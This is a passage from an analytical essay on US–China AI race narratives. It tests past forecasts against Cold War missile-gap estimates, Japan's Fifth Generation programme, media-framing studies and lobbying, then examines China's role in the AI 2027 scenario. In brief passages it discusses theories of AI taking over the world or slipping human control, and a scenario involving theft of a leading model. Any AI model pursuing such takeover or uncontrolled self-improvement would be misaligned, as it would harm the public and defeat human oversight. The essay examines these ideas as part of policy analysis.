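Lee's prediction that other countries would be left with "scraps" is the easiest to reject, since Taiwan's TSMC alone made a profit of more than $50 billion in 2025. His regional forecast was wrong about chips and data centres, which are overwhelmingly American in the Gulf, but it was more accurate about models.

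The general claim is scored "held in part" because it fits hardware far better than models. Most countries that want a large number of advanced AI chips can get them only from the American side, and outside a small group of suppliers and rich buyers, they mostly accept the terms they are offered. But a government can run Chinese models on American chips, and the UAE and Singapore have both built national projects on Chinese models. None of the older texts that divided the world into two blocs predicted that a country would get its chips from one and its models from the other.

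## Telling evidence from genre convention

The grades so far record whether each assumption came true, but not whether its author had good reason to believe it. Kai-Fu Lee was wrong about data, though he argued from real figures about WeChat. A thriller writer who gives two great powers an arms race only because thrillers need enemies may turn out to be right. That assumption is a genre convention, one that recurs because stories or advocacy of this kind need it, whatever the evidence.

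### Four questions about origin

- Evidence: did the author cite evidence that was available then and had a bearing on the claim?
- Need: would the plot or the policy request collapse without the assumption?
- Recurrence: does it appear in texts that disagree on everything else?
- Precedent: did the same pattern appear, and fail, in earlier rivalries?

Evidence matters most, because the other three can mislead. Writers who benefit when people believe in a threat may still be describing a real one. Recurrence is ambiguous too, because writers may reach the same conclusion from the same data. It points to convention only when they agree without having much evidence in common.

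### Bombers and missiles that weren't there

In 1955 the Soviet air force showed its new Bison bomber at an air display near Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten aircraft flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. Observers concluded that at least 20 were in service. Since some of any fleet is always under repair, analysts could assume a total of up to 40, and a series of overestimates followed.

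| American claim or forecast | Number | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bisons in service, US Air Force, 1956 | Almost 100 | None at nine bases photographed that July |
| Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, forecast of 1957 | 400–600 | Cut to 100–200 a year later |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960, CIA, late 1957 | 100 | Two deployed by the end of 1960 |
| The same, US Air Force, late 1957 | 500 | Two deployed by the end of 1960 |

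The photographs came from the U-2 spy plane, and *Metz, France* describes its flights. The bomber forecasts come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, and the missile figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* counts four Soviet missiles instead of two. Either way, the Air Force was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, and the United States never had fewer deployed missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

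The forecasters had mixed up capacity and plans. They estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared that with how many the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not start estimating what the Soviets probably would build until January 1960. Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The Air Force and the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, both gained from the high numbers, though nobody can prove that this is why they used them. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", because Soviet secrecy left so little evidence.

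Writers on AI repeated the mistake. A 2019 opinion piece in The Intercept quotes an analyst who worried that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while the US government was investing several billion. The analyst was comparing Chinese plans with American spending. Schmidt did something similar in 2017 when he presented Beijing's targets as a timetable for overtaking the United States.

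### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. The machines were meant to perform between 100 million and a billion logical steps a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing computers could.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate computing, and they called for an American national centre to compete. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the kind of AI the book described and had co-founded companies that sold it. American computer firms had already formed a research consortium. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years, and in 1984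 Congress relaxed antitrust rules for joint research.

Japan spent about $400 million on the project. When it ended in 1992, it had working prototypes but almost no customers, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that hardly anyone needed special machines for logic.

Japan was a real competitor, though. Its companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the same decade. People who were alarmed about Japanese AI went wrong because they treated a ministry's ten-year plan as a forecast, as many American readers later did with the State Council's 2017 plan.

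These precedents should be weighed against cases where a threat was underestimated, because false alarms make better stories than correct warnings. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A history of exaggerated threats is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it can't show that the next threat is exaggerated.

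### How common was the race story?

In *Contending Frames*, a CSET study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) measured how often the American press described AI as a competition. They searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They then looked for terms such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of the mention. They found 1,702 uses of what they call the Competition frame, compared with 688 of a frame about a world without work, 670 of one about an economic gold rush and 480 of one about killer robots.

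Competition was the most common of the four stories, but it appeared in only about 1.4 percent of articles on AI, and more than 95 percent used none of the four. Much of the competition wasn't between countries. Google was the organisation mentioned most often in articles that used this story, and about 30 percent of its uses came from three services that distribute press releases (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire). So the count doesn't support the idea that the press talked constantly about a race with China, which was much more prominent in the books and commission reports.

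He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", plus policy documents they selected by hand. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Writers who accept the narrative point to military investment and to AI having both civilian and military uses. Critics answer that the narrative exaggerates China's strength and helps technology companies and defence contractors. One of the reviewed works surveyed articles by Chinese military experts and found that most saw serious obstacles in their own army and expected the United States to stay ahead. Experts on both sides apparently see their own country's weaknesses most clearly. He and Heeks's search is biased towards critics, because many people who use a disputed phrase do so to dispute it.

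McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that news coverage of the AI race presents the rivalry as a clash between civilisations and revives older fears of Asia, including the "Japan panic" of the 1980s. McInerney closely read relevant articles, mainly American ones, from eight daily news alerts set up in 2022 and 2023. The study gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how typical such articles are. But Americans told much the same story about Japan, a democracy and an ally, so the story can't depend very much on facts about China.

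### Who promoted the race in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces who has used the story since 2017, and for what.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Room to develop facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| The US AI commission, 2021 | Research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
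| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill that would have required safety tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips for China |

In the last two rows, Anthropic and Nvidia take opposite positions on chip exports, but both say their policy would help America win. That shared goal therefore gives little reason to choose one policy over the other. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described how this works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

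Some of the claims were also hard to back up. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. By the spring of 2026, people were blaming Chinese propaganda for local opposition to American data centres, an explanation that experts considered far-fetched, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

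Transformer isn't a neutral source. The article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised arms-race talk since 2018. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET. Transformer discloses both connections, and the article criticises some of its funder's allies.

### A convenient story can still be true

Someone who profits from a claim may also believe it, and may be right. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the race story are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and He and Heeks find critics of the "cold war" label who say the same. The opposite story also serves some people's interests. Nvidia can sell more chips if China looks harmless, and people who want a treaty on AI have a reason to believe that Beijing isn't racing. Rejecting every claim that serves its author's interests would leave hardly anyone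 able to comment on US–China policy. Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim, but the check has to rely on something other than the author's motives.

A more troubling reply, for which there is some evidence, is that race talk helped to bring about the race it described. The AI commission asked for tighter export controls in 2021 and got them in 2022. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published its action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Work cited by He and Heeks suggests that when either government describes AI as a security matter, it encourages the other to do the same. Fear of a missile gap that didn't exist had real effects as well. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet missile test and Sputnik with starting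 or speeding up funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes.

Talk of an AI race probably made the chip controls and the retaliation easier to justify, but nobody has shown that either depended on it. One remark at a conference is weak evidence, and both governments had other reasons to want advanced AI. Beijing's 2017 plan came before most of the American lobbying.

### Where each assumption came from

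The table applies the four questions to the older texts. The resource claim has two rows because the arguments for data and for chips had very different origins.

| Assumption | Evidence at the time | Needed by plot or policy | Shared by opponents | Failed before | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Good for catching up, poor for passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part evidence, part convention |
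| Resource: data | Good for consumer apps | Yes | Partly | No close case | Evidence, stretched too far |
| Resource: chips | Detailed | Yes | No | Partly | Evidence |
| Shock | A few striking examples | Often | Yes | No | Convention with a true story behind it |
| Arms race | Thin | Yes | Yes | No | Convention |
| Two blocs | Very little | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Convention |
| Decisive lead | An argument, but no example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theory |

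Allison and Schmidt had plenty of evidence that China was catching up, but none that it would pass the United States. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding had already found China behind on three of his four drivers of AI. The inference that a country catching up will go on to pass seems to have come from the genre. Forecasters had made it before about Soviet missiles and Japanese computers. Anyone writing a warning also needs it, because saying that China may stay six months behind would not persuade Congress to spend $32 billion a year. Lee, who admired Chinese entrepreneurs, and Webb, who feared the Chinese state, both made the same inference.

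The data claim was an easier mistake to defend, because Lee generalised from the AI that made most of the money in 2018, which recommended products and targeted advertisements. Allison and Schmidt have less excuse for ranking brain power above computing power. By the time their paper came out in August 2020, calling China the "Saudi Arabia of data" was closer to a slogan than a finding. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, and it had released GPT-3 shortly before the paper appeared.

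CSET's claim about chips is the best contrast to "China is rising fast". Khan and Flynn named the companies that made each machine and gave market shares, prices and the generation of chip that Chinese factories could produce. A reader could check whether any company besides ASML sold EUV lithography machines. A second supplier would have seriously weakened the argument, whereas no single fact could have weakened the statement that China is rising fast as much.

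CSET also had a policy interest in chips mattering, since its plan for keeping China dependent relied on them. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traces the 2022 controls to officials who had worked at CSET or alongside its staff. Those officials could turn the plan into policy, but they didn't create ASML's monopoly. CSET passes the recurrence test, because almost nobody else put chips first. Its record on precedent is mixed, as Flynn's own example of the Chinese supercomputer shows. So an assumption can support a policy request and still come from evidence.

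The claim that a shock would make governments react rests on one famous success, Sputnik, which led to NASA. Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project also helped to set off a large American programme within two years, so precedent supports the claim. Governments reacted in both cases, although the estimates of how far ahead the rival was were wrong. But most writers who used "Sputnik moment" offered it as an analogy and didn't examine why some surprises change policy and others don't. The phrase was common enough for CSET's researchers to use "Sputnik" as a search term. It also suits stories, which need a turning point, and speakers who want prompt action.

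Earlier authors who assumed an arms race could cite Beijing's plan and growing military interest on both sides, but they had little evidence that either government was changing its AI policy in response to the other. The nuclear arms race was real even though the missile gap wasn't, so precedent doesn't count against the assumption. But it appears wherever an author needs urgency, even among lobbyists with opposite goals, so it is mostly convention.

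The two-bloc claim has the weakest basis, which is that two players make a better plot and a simpler briefing than twenty. The facts against it were public in 2018: TSMC was Taiwanese and ASML was Dutch. He and Heeks cite figures for 2020 on AI-related company patents that put the European Union level with China, and the rest of the world, excluding the United States, ahead of both. Even the Cold War was a poor model for two blocs, because by the 1980s the country Americans feared most in computing was Japan, a US ally.

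The decisive-lead claim doesn't fit the test very well, because it concerns a technology that doesn't exist yet. The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the obvious failed precedent, but the claim's defenders argue that AI is different because it can improve itself, and a reader can examine the steps of that argument. The claim also recurs among people who disagree about what follows. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect the winner to dominate the world and those who expect AI to destroy humanity largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether anyone could control it. Tegmark's story needs a decisive lead as well, since his small team couldn't otherwise take over the world. The idea began as theory, though its convenience for storytelling may have helped it spread.

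### China's part in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) drops two of the older assumptions and keeps most of the others. China never takes the lead, and it is short of chips rather than rich in data. There is evidence for both its share of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, about 12 percent, and its lag of about six months. The rest of its role is more familiar. China "wakes up" that summer, when its leader nationalises AI research and starts to gather the chips at a single site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the leading American company's best model. America's allies know almost nothing until August, by which time officials on both sides think a lead of months could decide a war. These events aren't arbitrary, since the authors worked with experts and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and espionage of this kind is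 a real danger. But the plot also depends on them, because with so few chips China would fall too far behind to frighten anyone without the theft. In the authors' own summary, China is "only a few months behind" when the Americans have to decide whether to slow down, which is a large part of why the decision is hard. The awakening is already due, and in the spring of 2026 Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise the country's compute.
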